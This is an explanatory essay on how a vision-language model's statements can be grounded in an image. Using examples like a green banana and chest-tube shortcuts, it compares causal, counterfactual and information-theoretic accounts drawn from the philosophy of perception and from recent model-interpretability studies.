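# What it would mean for a multimodal model's statements to be grounded in what it sees

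## What can it mean to say that a model's statement is grounded in an image?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People ask these models questions about photographs, charts or medical scans, and the answers are useful only if they depend on the image in the right way. Researchers call an answer that meets this requirement "grounded" in the image. Philosophers and cognitive scientists used the word long before these models existed, and it has never had a single meaning.

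Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of a banana and asks "What colour is the banana?" The model answers "Yellow". At least four situations could lie behind that answer:

- The banana in the photograph is yellow, and the model read the colour off the image.
- The banana is yellow, but the model guessed. It would have answered "yellow" whatever the photograph showed.
- The banana is green, and the model says yellow anyway.
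- There is no photograph. The user forgot to attach it, and the model answers as if it were there.

Suppose a model is asked what color the banana in a photograph is. If the banana is yellow, the answer "yellow" is correct whether the model read the color from the image or guessed it, so scoring only for accuracy can't distinguish the two. A green banana can, because a guess based on the question alone would still be "yellow," while the image supports "green." If there is no photograph, "yellow" is neither true nor false of the image, because there is no image to describe.

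*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) used bananas to explain how systems that answered questions about images could score well while making little use of the images. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, a system can learn to answer "yellow" whenever a question contains the words "what", "colour" and "bananas", without finding the banana in the image. A system trained on the questions alone gave the right answer about 44% of the time on a standard test set of the period. On a rearranged version of the data, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing, a question-only system scored about 16%. Today's models read images far better than the systems of 2019 did, but they also have much more to guess from, because most of them contain a language model trained on a large part of the text on the internet.

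### How a vision-language model arrives at an answer

A typical vision-language model consists of an image encoder joined to a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) describes a common design in which the encoder divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. One version of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels in patches of 14 by 14, so a photograph of a banana becomes a grid of 24 by 24 patches, or 576. The encoder passes these vectors through many layers of computation, which combine information from different parts of the picture.

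The language model also represents text as vectors, one for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Engineers join the two components with a learned mapping that converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside those for the text. These vectors are the image tokens. For the banana, the language model receives one sequence containing the image tokens and the question's tokens. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, perhaps 0.9 for "yellow" and 0.04 for "green", selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

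The model therefore processes the image and question in a single calculation, and its output doesn't show how much each contributed. Without the photograph, the model still computes a probability for every possible next token from the question alone, and "yellow" is still likely to rank near the top. Models sometimes confidently describe an image that nobody supplied, an error known as "mirage".

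A model's prior is what it would answer from the question and its training alone, without this particular image. Training on text makes priors strong. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a very large body of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable in that context. Sentences about yellow bananas thus lead the model to associate "banana" with "yellow". In many designs, engineers then keep the language model's parameters fixed and train only the mapping from the image encoder, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The association is therefore in place before the model receives any images.

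Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, put a number on the strength of a prior. Their example is a beach scene in which women are playing soccer and men are playing volleyball, with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach" for the model to complete. The words alone favour "volleyball". The score compares two probabilities that the model assigns without the image, one for its own text-only guess $\hat{w}$ and one for the correct word $w^{\text{gold}}$:

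$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\hat{w} \mid \text{text})}{P(\hat{w} \mid \text{text}) + P(w^{\text{gold}} \mid \text{text})}$$

If the text gave "volleyball" a probability of 0.6 and "soccer" 0.1, the score would be 0.6 divided by 0.7, or about 0.86. A score of 0.5 would mean the text favoured neither word. Fang and colleagues tested five models on 2,839 such items, this time with the image, and in every model a higher score went with a lower chance of a correct completion. How often words occur in web text seems to explain part of this. In *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), word frequency helped predict when a model would give the answer favoured by the prior instead of the one shown in the image, and for most models this link largely disappeared once the analysis included the prior itself.

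When the model says "volleyball" of the women on the beach or "yellow" of the green banana, it makes an error called a prior override: it gives the answer its prior supports, although the image shows otherwise. The output alone does not show where in the computation the error arose. The encoder may have failed to encode the banana's green color, or information about the color may have reached the language model but had too little effect on the final probabilities.

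To tell such possibilities apart, researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes an input. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as the banana's colour from the activations. If the probe succeeds, this indicates that the activations contain that information. To test whether the model's answer depends on it, researchers use patching. They copy activations from one run of the model into another, for example from a run on a green banana into a run on a yellow one, and check whether the answer changes.

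Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a simple example, Othello-GPT, a network that learned only from records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. When they edited the activations to switch a piece from one player to the other, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The reasoning is the same as in patching, although the researchers edited the activations directly instead of copying them from another run.

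### From symbols to pictures

Much of the discussion of grounding in AI goes back to *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990). Harnad criticized the symbolic approach to modelling the mind, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules. The rules operate only on the shapes of the symbols, and the interpretation of the symbols as standing for things comes from people. Harnad asked how the meaning of the symbols could belong to the system itself.

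Harnad illustrated the problem with the example of learning Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, which defines every unknown word using other unknown words. This would be hard for a person who already speaks another language, but perhaps not hopeless, since codebreakers do something similar with ancient scripts by relying on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language this way. He added in a footnote that access to the entire body of Chinese literature would make no difference, which applies quite directly to language models that learn from text alone.

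Harnad's solution was to build meaning up from the senses. A system would first form internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensory surfaces, which would let it judge whether two inputs were alike. From these copies it would extract the features that reliably distinguish a category, such as horses, from everything else. The names of these categories would be the basic symbols, and other symbols could be grounded by combining them. Someone who had learned to recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes". Harnad proposed neural networks as a natural way to learn the categories.

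A vision-language model somewhat resembles this design, since a neural network extracts visual features and connects them with words. But Harnad did not think a sensory copy had meaning in itself. He wrote that an internal copy of a horse no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. On his account, giving a language model pictures would not be enough, and much would depend on what the system could do with them.

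Coelho Mollo and Millière take up Harnad's question for language models, which compute over vectors where older systems manipulated symbols. Before answering it, they distinguish five kinds of grounding that the literature often confuses:

- Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing in the world that it is about. The word "Paris" refers to the city, and so, arguably, does a map of Paris.
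- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word with representations of sensation or movement inside the same system. For "banana" these might include how a banana looks and how one peels it.
- Relational grounding connects words with other words, as "bachelor" is connected with "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding takes place between speakers, who work towards a shared understanding of what they are saying. Two people might settle in conversation whether a greenish banana still counts as yellow.
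- Epistemic grounding connects expressions with a store of information. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, consulted a stored set of medical facts and rules.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, of these, only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Linking a word to a visual representation, to other words or to a database does not explain how any of those came to be about the world. They conclude that image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They believe a model without image input can achieve it, given a suitable training history. Attaching an image encoder to a finished language model gives its words a form of sensorimotor grounding, but leaves unchanged whatever reference to the world they had acquired from text. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts the five-way division but rejects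 this conclusion. In his view, grounding is something that living organisms achieve through encounters with the world before they have language, and a language model only borrows the connection from the people who rate its outputs.

Jones and colleagues have tested sensorimotor grounding, the kind that most obviously involves pictures. They adapted a psychology experiment in which a sentence implies a visual detail without stating it. For instance, an eagle in the sky has its wings outstretched, while an eagle in a nest has them folded. ImageBind, a model that represents text, images and sounds in one shared space, tended to place sentences closer to the pictures that matched the implied shape or colour. It showed no such tendency for size, orientation or the loudness of sounds. These results are about how a model connects sentences with appearances in general, so a model could get a perfect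 score on this test and still answer a question about a particular photograph without using the photograph.

According to *Grounded and Well-rounded* (Mickus, Zosa and Paperno, 2023), language engineers tend to use "grounding" to mean linking text to some other source, such as images, video or a second language. The paper distinguishes weak grounding from strong grounding. A system is weakly grounded if it has access to another kind of input besides the text it processes. A vision-language model is therefore weakly grounded in all four banana situations, including the one with no photograph, because weak grounding is a property of the system and not of the answer. Strong grounding requires that the other input change how the system processes language in some non-trivial way. Mickus and colleagues found some evidence of such a change. Models with additional training on video or Chinese captions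 made slightly different predictions from those that had learned from English alone, even when the models were matched for accuracy and given only English text.

In computer vision, grounding is also the name of a task in which a model is given a picture and a phrase, such as "the banana on the left", and has to mark the region the phrase describes, usually with a box. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) treats this task separately from question answering, and examines a small set of components that direct the model's processing to the relevant part of the picture. With those components switched off, the model still answered questions fluently, but it lost its focus on the visual evidence and its answers became unfaithful to the image. Locating an object is a separate ability from reporting its colour, so a model may draw an accurate box around a green banana and still call the banana yellow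 because of its prior that bananas are yellow.

### The meaning of a word and the basis of an answer

These uses conflate two questions. The first is what the word "yellow" is about when a model produces it, and whether it is about anything apart from how human readers interpret it. Harnad's problem and most of the five kinds of grounding concern this question. The second is what the basis of this particular answer is, meaning whatever the answer in fact rests on. The basis may be the image, the prior, a hint in the wording of the question or some mixture of them.

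The banana example shows that answering the first question does not settle the second. The model produces the same word in all four situations, and if "yellow" refers to a colour when the model reads it off a photograph, it refers to the same colour when the model guesses. Only its basis for using the word differs. Similarly, a person who says "it's raining" without looking out of the window says something meaningful, but does not base it on the weather outside.

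A response can also depend entirely on what a system senses while its meaning remains in doubt. Harnad describes a system that reliably responds "horse" whenever a horse is present but can do nothing else with the word. He denies that this response means "this is a horse", because the system cannot combine the word with others to form propositions.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows the difference within a single model. It uses 469 images of everyday objects in the wrong colours, such as a blue strawberry, and asks two questions about each. "What color is this strawberry here?" calls for the colour in the picture, and "What color is a strawberry usually?" calls for general knowledge. The main analysis keeps only the cases in which the model answers both correctly, which for the strawberry means answering "blue" to the first question and "red" to the second. The study describes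 the model as "visual-grounded" under the first question and "prior-grounded" under the second, so grounding here means the source that the question requires the model to use. Both answers are true, although "red" would be wrong as an answer to the first question, and there is no reason to think that colour words change their meaning between the two.

A theory of meaning therefore leaves open how a statement must be related to an image to be grounded in it. Work on perception, information and mental content suggests three possible relations. A statement has causal grounding if what the image shows caused it in a suitable way. It has informational grounding if it reduces uncertainty about what the image shows. It has representational grounding if it comes from an internal state whose function is to stand for what the image shows, and which can therefore be correct or mistaken.

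## Is a statement grounded if the image caused it?

A model's answer of "yellow" has the right kind of basis if the model gives it because the banana in the photograph is yellow, but not if it would have said "yellow" of any banana. The word "because" suggests that grounding is a matter of causes. Philosophers have worked out this idea in detail for seeing. According to a causal theory of perception, a person sees an object only if the object causes the person's visual experience. For a vision-language model, the image takes the place of the object and the answer takes the place of the experience. The comparison requires only that an answer can match an image without being caused by it, not that the model has experiences.

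### When the answer matches by accident

Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, described a person to whom it looks as if there is a clock on the shelf. A clock really is there, in plain view, but an expert is producing the impression by stimulating the person's brain or by something like hypnotic suggestion, and the impression would stay the same if somebody took the clock away. Grice thought we would be inclined to deny that this person sees the clock, because the clock plays no part in producing the impression. In another of Grice's examples, someone seems to see a pillar straight ahead, and there is one, but a mirror in between reflects a similar pillar from elsewhere. The person sees the reflected pillar, apparently because that is the one that affects how things look.

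The lucky guess about the banana has the same form as the clock case. The answer matches the photograph, but the model would have given the same answer if the banana had been green.

In a 1974 essay that Hyman quotes and criticises in *The Evidence of our Senses*, P. F. Strawson argued that perceiving is too closely linked to knowing for someone who is "merely flukishly right" to count as perceiving. He held that the perceiver's impression must be dependable, and that a dependable impression must depend causally on the facts.

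A prior, however, can be reliable without any help from the image, since a model that always answers "yellow" will usually be right about a banana's color. In *Perception, Vision and Causation* (in Noe and Thompson's anthology *Vision and Mind*, 2002), Paul Snowdon made the general point against a later argument of Strawson's. He observed that experiences could reliably match the world if some further cause produced both. Here the further cause is that bananas are mostly yellow, which explains both why people describe them as yellow in the texts that models learn from and why they look yellow in photographs.

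Hyman objects that genuine perception does not exclude flukes either. Suppose a spectator sees a famous sprinter at a track and correctly identifies her, not knowing that she has an identical twin who also races. The spectator is right only by luck. A photograph of the sprinter could likewise cause a model to name her correctly, even though a photograph of the twin would have caused the same answer. An answer can therefore have either causal grounding or reliability without the other.

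### Dependence across many images

Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, showed that a scene can cause a person to have an experience that matches it without the person seeing the scene. In one example, the scene consists mostly of a wizard whose spell makes the viewer hallucinate at random, and the hallucination happens to match the scene. In another, a blind person wears a light meter wired to electrodes in the brain. Whenever the scene is bright enough, the electrodes produce the experience of one particular landscape, which happens to be the one in front of the person.

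According to Lewis, the wizard's victim and the wearer of the light meter lack a suitable pattern of counterfactual dependence, meaning dependence on how things would have gone if the scene had been different. The unusual mechanism is not the problem. A prosthetic eye made of a camera, a computer and electrodes might work quite unlike a natural eye, and a blind person who used one would still see. By the same reasoning, an image encoder need not resemble human vision. Lewis required a large class of alternative scenes, divided into many groups. Any scene in the class would cause a closely matching experience, and scenes from different groups would cause different experiences. He required different experiences because of cases like total darkness, where the same experience matches every pitch-dark scene and the viewer can't tell the scenes apart. He treated these requirements as a matter of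 degree and allowed exceptions. For example, a person can see now even if a laser beam in the scene would have blinded them.

For the banana, let $x$ be the photograph, $q$ the question and $f(x, q)$ the model's answer. Let $x_c$ be the same photograph after an intervention that sets the banana's colour to $c$ and leaves everything else alone. The answer depends on the colour, in the simplest sense, if

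$$f(x_c, q) \neq f(x, q) \quad \text{for at least one colour } c.$$

Lewis's condition is stronger. It requires $f(x_c, q)$ to name the colour $c$ for every $c$ in a wide range, so a model that says "yellow" of yellow bananas and "brown" of all others would fail it. Because the model computes probabilities, we can also measure how strongly the answer depends on the colour:

$$D = P(\text{yellow} \mid x, q) - P(\text{yellow} \mid x_{\text{green}}, q)$$

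When the banana turns green, the probability of "yellow" might fall from 0.95 to 0.05 if the model reads the colour, so $D$ is 0.90. If the model guesses, the probability might fall only to 0.94, so $D$ is 0.01.

The formula uses an intervention because comparing unaltered photographs can mislead. Lewis imagined a viewer who has random hallucinations, which a computer predicts a few seconds ahead and matches on a screen in front of the viewer. The viewer's experience always agrees with the screen, but the screen has no effect on it. Similarly, a model that guesses colour from the type of fruit will say "yellow" for bananas and "red" for strawberries, and its answers will closely match the colours in a thousand ordinary photographs. Changing the colour of one banana breaks the match, because the model will still say "yellow". Experiments that edit images use this kind of test.

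### The relevant part of the image

Almost everything about an image has some effect on a vision-language model's output. The model processes the image tokens together with the question, so a darker background or a more compressed file will usually shift the answer probabilities a little. In the example above, even the guessing model's probability moved by 0.01. If any effect were enough for causal grounding, nearly every answer to a question about an image would qualify, including the lucky guess.

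Grice noticed the same problem with seeing. The sun and the viewer's eyes also help cause visual impressions, but the viewer does not see them in every scene. H. H. Price had suggested excluding them because a change in the sun would affect all of the viewer's impressions, whereas a change in a perceived object would affect only some. In reply, Grice imagined a dark night on which a separate torch lights each of several objects. Tampering with one torch changes how only one object looks, even if the torch itself is hidden from the viewer. The object seen therefore can't be distinguished from other causes by how many of the viewer's impressions it affects.

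The difficulty is more serious with medical images. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often drain it through a tube. X-rays that show a chest tube are therefore often labeled "pneumothorax", and a model may learn to rely on the tube. If such a model answers "pneumothorax" for an X-ray that shows both the trapped air and the tube, the answer is true and the image caused it. But the model would give the same answer if we edited out the air and left the tube, and would stop giving it if we edited out only the tube.

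This is a good reason to require that a statement depend on the relevant part of the image, meaning the feature whose presence or absence makes the statement true or false. Here that feature is air in the chest, and a doctor who reads the statement will take it as evidence of that air. A model that relies on the tube is most likely to fail with patients whom nobody has treated yet, and they most need the diagnosis.

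A statement can also depend on the wrong feature of the right object. If a user asks "What colour is this fruit?", the model may recognise a banana by its shape and then answer "yellow" from its prior that bananas are yellow. The image still affects the answer, since a photograph of a strawberry would have produced a different one. Only changing the banana's colour while keeping its shape would show that the model had not used the colour.

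*Evidence-RL* trains models to rely on the relevant region of an image, and *Evidence-RL* (2026) distinguishes this from mere sensitivity to the image. The method measures how much support an answer loses when the training procedure neutralises a region $R$, by replacing the image tokens there with the average of neighbouring tokens. With $y$ for the answer and $x_{-R}$ for the image without the information in $R$, the score is

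$$L(R) = \ln \frac{P(y \mid x, q)}{P(y \mid x_{-R}, q)}$$

If the probability of the answer falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The method compares this drop with the drops for other regions of similar size, and gives correct answers a larger reward when the supposedly relevant region matters more than the others. The score can therefore distinguish responses that an accuracy check would treat alike. On counting tasks, 90% of the groups of sampled responses included some with the same answer but different rewards, compared with only 5% on questions about whether an object was present.

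A single region can still contain several features. Neutralising the banana removes both its shape and its colour, so a model that recognises the shape but recalls the colour could get a high score. Similarly, a chest tube may run through the part of the X-ray that shows the trapped air, so neutralising that part would remove both.

McGinn argues in *Color and Causality* that people can see an object's colour without the colour causing them to see it, and treats this as a straightforward counterexample to the causal theory. Even if the objection holds for human vision, it is weaker for a model, because a digital photograph stores colours as numbers and the model takes those numbers as input.

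### Why the right path is hard to define

Sometimes a cause produces the expected effect by such an odd route, which philosophers call a deviant causal chain, that the result does not seem to count. The wizard's spell is an example from perception. In the theory of action, a person's wish to drop a glass might make their hand shake so much that they drop it, though not on purpose.

Grice proposed to define the right route by example. The object must contribute to the impression in the kind of way that a hand, seen in good light, contributes to its looking as if there is a hand there. Specialists can find out what that way is. Grice compared this to a "blank space" in the ordinary concept, which explains how people can know what seeing is without knowing optics. Lewis replied that requiring the normal process would exclude the prosthetic eye. Widening "normal" to include it would rely on a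 prior judgement about which processes are ways of seeing. For vision-language models, there isn't even an agreed example, like the hand in good light, to start from.

Lewis's condition did not exclude the wizard. In a later postscript, also in *Vision and Mind*, Lewis admitted this and credited Cliff Landesman with spotting the mistake in 1984. Ordinary scenes without the wizard would have caused matching experiences in the usual way, so the case had the wide range of alternatives that the condition required. To maintain that the victim does not see, Lewis appealed to three further considerations: the mechanism is abnormal, the match was improbable even given the scene, and only scenes quite unlike the actual one would have produced a match. Lewis thought these could overturn a clear case of seeing only if all of them applied to an extreme degree.

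An image version might be a photograph with a patch of digital noise that makes the model name an arbitrary colour, which happens to be the right one. On clean photographs the model reads colours perfectly. If the alternatives include all photographs, Lewis's condition counts the answer as grounded. The formula for the banana does not, because it keeps the noise in place while the colour changes, and the answers would then have no regular relation to the colours. Keeping the noise in place seems the better way to judge a single statement, but the verdict then depends on what we hold fixed.

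Some philosophers doubt that anyone can say in general which causal path is the right one. Donald Davidson required that a person's reasons cause an action "in the right way", but thought that attempts to specify the way were hopeless and even harmful. Keil defends this position in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*. Sosa (2015) is more optimistic, and in *On Metaphysical Analysis* offers a joint solution for action, perception and knowledge. He considers an account of knowledge as belief that is right through competence, not luck. Applied to images, a grounded answer would be one that is right because the model exercised an ability to read colours. The answers in the noisy photograph and chest tube cases would not qualify. We would still need to know which ability the model exercised on a given occasion, which we can't tell from the answer alone.

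Researchers can use probes and patching to test for a more specific path inside the model, in which the banana's colour changes an internal state and that state changes the answer. This fills in part of Grice's blank space. It does not give a general definition, but it lets researchers rule out a particular deviant route, such as the one from shape to "banana" to "yellow".

### When the image and the prior would each be enough

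Suppose the model reads "yellow" off a photograph of a yellow banana, but its prior that bananas are yellow is so strong that it would have called a green one yellow too. The colour in the photograph caused the answer, even though the answer would have been the same if the banana were green.

Lewis described a similar case in which a person's eyes work normally and the scene causes a matching experience. But a censor stands by to make sure that the person has exactly this experience whatever the scene. The censor does nothing because the scene happens to produce the right experience, but it would have stepped in otherwise. Lewis concluded that the person does not see, because they cannot tell one scene from another and the match is a lucky accident.

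In *Censored Vision*, Le Catt (1982) called this a clear case of seeing. (Bruce Le Catt was a pen name of Lewis's, so Lewis wrote both sides of the dispute.) The argument relies on stepwise dependence. Each step from image to answer depends on the one before it, even though the answer does not depend on the image. A yellow banana puts the model into an internal state that carries the information "yellow", and that state leads to the answer. A green banana would have produced a different state. If that state had somehow occurred during the run on the yellow banana, when nothing had triggered the censor, the answer would have been "green".

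Patching comes close to creating this situation. If colour activations from the green banana change the answer to "green" in the run on the yellow one, this is evidence that colour information affects the answer in the yellow run, even if the model calls the green banana yellow without patching. But Le Catt also required the censor to be separate from the mechanism that produces the experience, and conceded that there would be no clear verdict otherwise. In a vision-language model, the prior and the image information pass through many of the same layers, so they may not be separable in this way.

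Often both the image and the prior will affect the answer. Suppose the model sums their contributions to get a score $s$, and the probability of "yellow" rather than "green" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The prior contributes 3. The image contributes 2 if the banana is yellow and −2 if it is green. For the yellow banana, the score is 5 and the probability is 0.99, and either contribution alone would have made "yellow" the likelier answer. For the green banana, the score is 1 and the probability is 0.73, so "yellow" is still likelier. $D$ is therefore 0.99 − 0.73 = 0.26, an effect of the image that comparing only the answers would miss.

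Snowdon gives further cases in which a person sees an object although things would have looked the same without it. In one, a person has taken a drug that would make them hallucinate a clock, and only the noise of the real clock in front of them prevents the hallucination. Mirages raise the possibility that a model might likewise use a photograph to describe it correctly, even though it would have produced the same description with no photograph. Getting the same answer without the image shows that the prior was enough to produce it, but not that the model ignored the image when it had one.

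If causal grounding concerns what produced a particular statement, Le Catt's verdict fits it better than Lewis's. But Lewis's verdict matters more to someone who has to rely on the model, because they can't learn that a banana is green from a model that would have output "yellow" in any case.

### The disjunctivist objection

Philosophers called disjunctivists reject the idea that seeing consists of an inner experience with the right cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* traces the view to J. M. Hinton, with later versions by Snowdon, John McDowell and M. G. F. Martin. On this view, when it looks to someone as if there is a clock, either a clock looks that way to them or it only seems to them that something does. The causal theorist instead assumes that both situations involve the same kind of experience, which a clock may or may not have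 caused.

Snowdon compares the causal theory with a bad theory of marriage, according to which being married to someone means being a spouse and having that person as the cause of this. The marriage theory fails because being a spouse already means being married to somebody. If seeing is similar, the object is part of what happens when a person sees it, and there is no separate experience for the object to cause. The disjunctivist can also explain Grice's clock example. Everything that happened would have happened without the clock, so the clock cannot have looked any way to the person. Snowdon accepts that there are good empirical reasons to think that seeing an object involves being affected by it. He doubts only that this is part of the ordinary concept of seeing, and does not claim to have refuted the causal theory.

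The objection is weaker when the effect is a statement. A model can output the word "yellow" with or without a photograph, so the two cases share an item that the image may or may not have caused. A disjunctivist could still say that reading a colour and guessing it are different acts that end in the same word. Even then, a model could not read the colour off a photograph that had no effect on it, and researchers would still have to intervene on the image or the activations to find out which act took place.

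## Is a statement grounded if it carries information about the image?

To find out whether an image caused an answer, we have to work out what the model would have answered if given a different image. Most users can't do that. They get one answer, and they want to learn something about the image from it. This suggests a different account of grounding, in which a statement is grounded if it carries information about what the image shows.

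### Dretske's definition

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave "carrying information" an exact meaning in a book of 1981, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restated the definition. A signal $r$ carries the information that an object $s$ has the property $F$ when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

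where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is no chance that the tank is empty. In the banana example the signal is the answer "yellow", $s$ is the banana in the photograph and $F$ is being yellow.

The information a statement carries can depend heavily on what the listener already knows. If a chess player knows that the opponent's knight is on one of two squares and learns that it is not on the first, the player can work out that it is on the second. In the same way, "it isn't green" carries the information that the banana is yellow to a user who knows that it must be one or the other. A user who has already looked at the banana gets no information about its colour from the model.

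Dretske had several reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, an answer could carry the information that a banana is yellow and the information that it is ripe, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that it is both. Small losses would also add up along a chain. Dretske thought that a perfect copy of a copy should still carry the original information, which he called the xerox principle, but two steps with a probability of 0.91 each can leave less than 0.9 overall. This matters for a vision-language model because the colour has to pass through a camera, a file, an encoder and a language model. Finally, Dretske wanted information to be enough for knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, a person who draws a ball without looking does not know that it is red.

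One objection is that almost nothing has a probability of 1, since the spring in a voltmeter could always break. Dretske replied that we calculate the probabilities while holding certain stable circumstances fixed, which he called the channel conditions. Similarly, we ignore the air in a refrigerator when we call it empty. For a photograph, the channel conditions might include that the file arrived intact and that the software resized it in the usual way. Dretske accepted that the choice of conditions is partly pragmatic.

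In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, Scarantino argues that this is not enough. Even if we ignore faulty wiring, children sometimes ring a doorbell and run away, so the ring does not guarantee a visitor. A model's misreadings seem more like the children than the faulty wiring, because they happen in normal operation, and their frequency is one of the things we want to measure. If we treated them as violations of the channel conditions, any model that sometimes read the colour correctly would count as a perfect source of information.

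### Information as a change in probability

In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes called the requirement of probability 1 a mistake, and several later accounts drop it. On these accounts, a signal carries information about something if it changes the probability of that thing. A vervet monkey's eagle call carries information about eagles because an eagle is more likely to be nearby when a monkey gives the call, even though some calls are false alarms.

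Brian Skyrms defined a signal's content as a list of how much the signal changes the probability of each possible state of the world. Scarantino thinks the list should also include the resulting probabilities, because a signal can raise a probability a great deal and still leave it low, as in the calculation below.

### Two models and the same bananas

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, from 1948, provides a way to measure the information in a model's answers. Let $C$ be the colour of the banana in the photograph, $A$ the model's answer and $q$ the question, which stays the same throughout. The uncertainty about the colour before the model answers is the entropy

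$$H(C \mid q) = -\sum_c P(c \mid q) \log_2 P(c \mid q),$$

and the mutual information is the amount by which the answer reduces this uncertainty on average:

$$I(A; C \mid q) = H(C \mid q) - H(C \mid A, q).$$

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The question has to stay fixed because its wording can also supply information. For example, the word "banana" is enough to suggest the answer "yellow".

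Now suppose 90% of the bananas are yellow and 10% are green. The entropy of the colour is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, so answers can carry at most this much information about the colour on average.

Model A answers "yellow" every time and is right for 90% of the photographs. The probability that the banana is yellow is 0.9 both before and after a user gets the answer, so the mutual information is 0 bits.

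Model B looks at the banana but makes mistakes. It is right 85% of the time for yellow bananas and 85% of the time for green ones. Its answers divide the photographs as follows:

| | Answer "yellow" | Answer "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 | 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 |
| Green banana | 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 | 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 |
| Total | 0.780 | 0.220 |

If Model B answers "yellow", the probability that the banana is yellow rises to 0.765/0.780, or 0.98, leaving 0.137 bits of uncertainty. If it answers "green", the probability of green rises from 0.10 to 0.085/0.220, or 0.39, leaving 0.962 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.78 × 0.137 + 0.22 × 0.962, or about 0.32 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.47 − 0.32 = 0.15 bits, about a third of the 0.47 bits available.

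Model B is less accurate than Model A, but only Model B's answers carry any information about the banana's colour. By Dretske's stricter definition, neither model's "yellow" carries the information that the banana is yellow, because even when Model B says "yellow", there is a 2% chance that the banana is green.

Model B is more useful than Model A for some purposes but not for others. After Model B answers "green", the banana is more likely to be yellow than green, by 0.61 to 0.39. This is Scarantino's case of a probability that rises a lot but stays low. A user who only wants to guess the colour therefore does best to guess "yellow" whatever Model B answers, and will be right exactly as often as with Model A. Model B helps when it is important not to miss a green banana. It answers "green" for 22% of the photographs, and these contain 85% of the green bananas. A hospital that uses a model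 to find a rare condition usually has the same need to avoid missing cases.

### Information without use, and use without information

A model's answer can carry information about an image even if the model didn't use the image to produce it. Suppose each photograph comes with the caption "a yellow banana" or "a green banana", and the model copies the colour from the caption. If the captions are correct, its answers carry all 0.47 bits of information about the banana's colour.

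Something similar happens in medical imaging. In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive a scan and a short caption and outline the diseased area. Each colonoscopy caption included the word "small", "medium" or "large", which a template had generated from the correct outline, with "small" meaning less than 8% of the image. The caption therefore contained part of the answer. On six of seven test sets, a statistical model given only the captions explained 54 to 77% of the variation in the size of the diseased area.

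The published models used this. On colonoscopy images and chest X-rays, captions cut down to the words about extent gave 84 to 98% of the improvement that full captions gave over empty ones. Calling a polyp a rock in the caption made no difference, but changing "small" to "large" made a model mark large areas of healthy tissue. The models still used the image to find the polyp, but much of the size information in their outlines came from the caption.

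File names can leak information in the same way. Many public collections of dental images include words such as "caries" or "fracture" in their file or folder names. *Prompt-Based Caption Generation for Single-Tooth Dental Images Using Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the researchers removed such names as a precaution before asking a model to describe the teeth. They did not measure whether the model would have used the names.

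One remedy is to hold the whole text input fixed, including any caption or file name, rather than just the question. A model that copies the caption then carries no further information, because its answer never varies. But if the caption is reliable, a model that reads the colour from the photograph carries no further information either, because we already know from the caption that the banana is yellow.

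*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes this kind of overlap using a method called partial information decomposition. The method divides the information that an image and a text provide about the correct answer into four parts:

$$I(\text{image}, \text{text}; \text{answer}) = R + U_{\text{image}} + U_{\text{text}} + S.$$

$R$ is information that both inputs provide, each $U$ is information that only one provides, and $S$ is information that only the two together provide. When the caption is correct, the banana's colour belongs to $R$. Whether the caption gives the right colour belongs mostly to $S$, because checking it requires both the caption and the photograph. But the decomposition describes what the inputs provide, and a model may take the information in $R$ from either one.

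Pairing an image with a mismatched caption can help show which of the two a model's statement came from. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) gave 11 models an image with a caption for something else, and asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. The best models, such as the larger Qwen2.5-VL, almost always answered from the source they were asked about, while many smaller ones often confused the two. This shows that a model can keep the sources apart when they conflict, though it may still rely on either when they agree.

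In the opposite case, an answer depends on the image but carries no information about the thing in question. Suppose a model answers "yellow" whenever the photograph is brighter than average and "green" otherwise. The image determines every answer, but if brightness is unrelated to the banana's colour, the answers carry information only about brightness and 0 bits about the colour.

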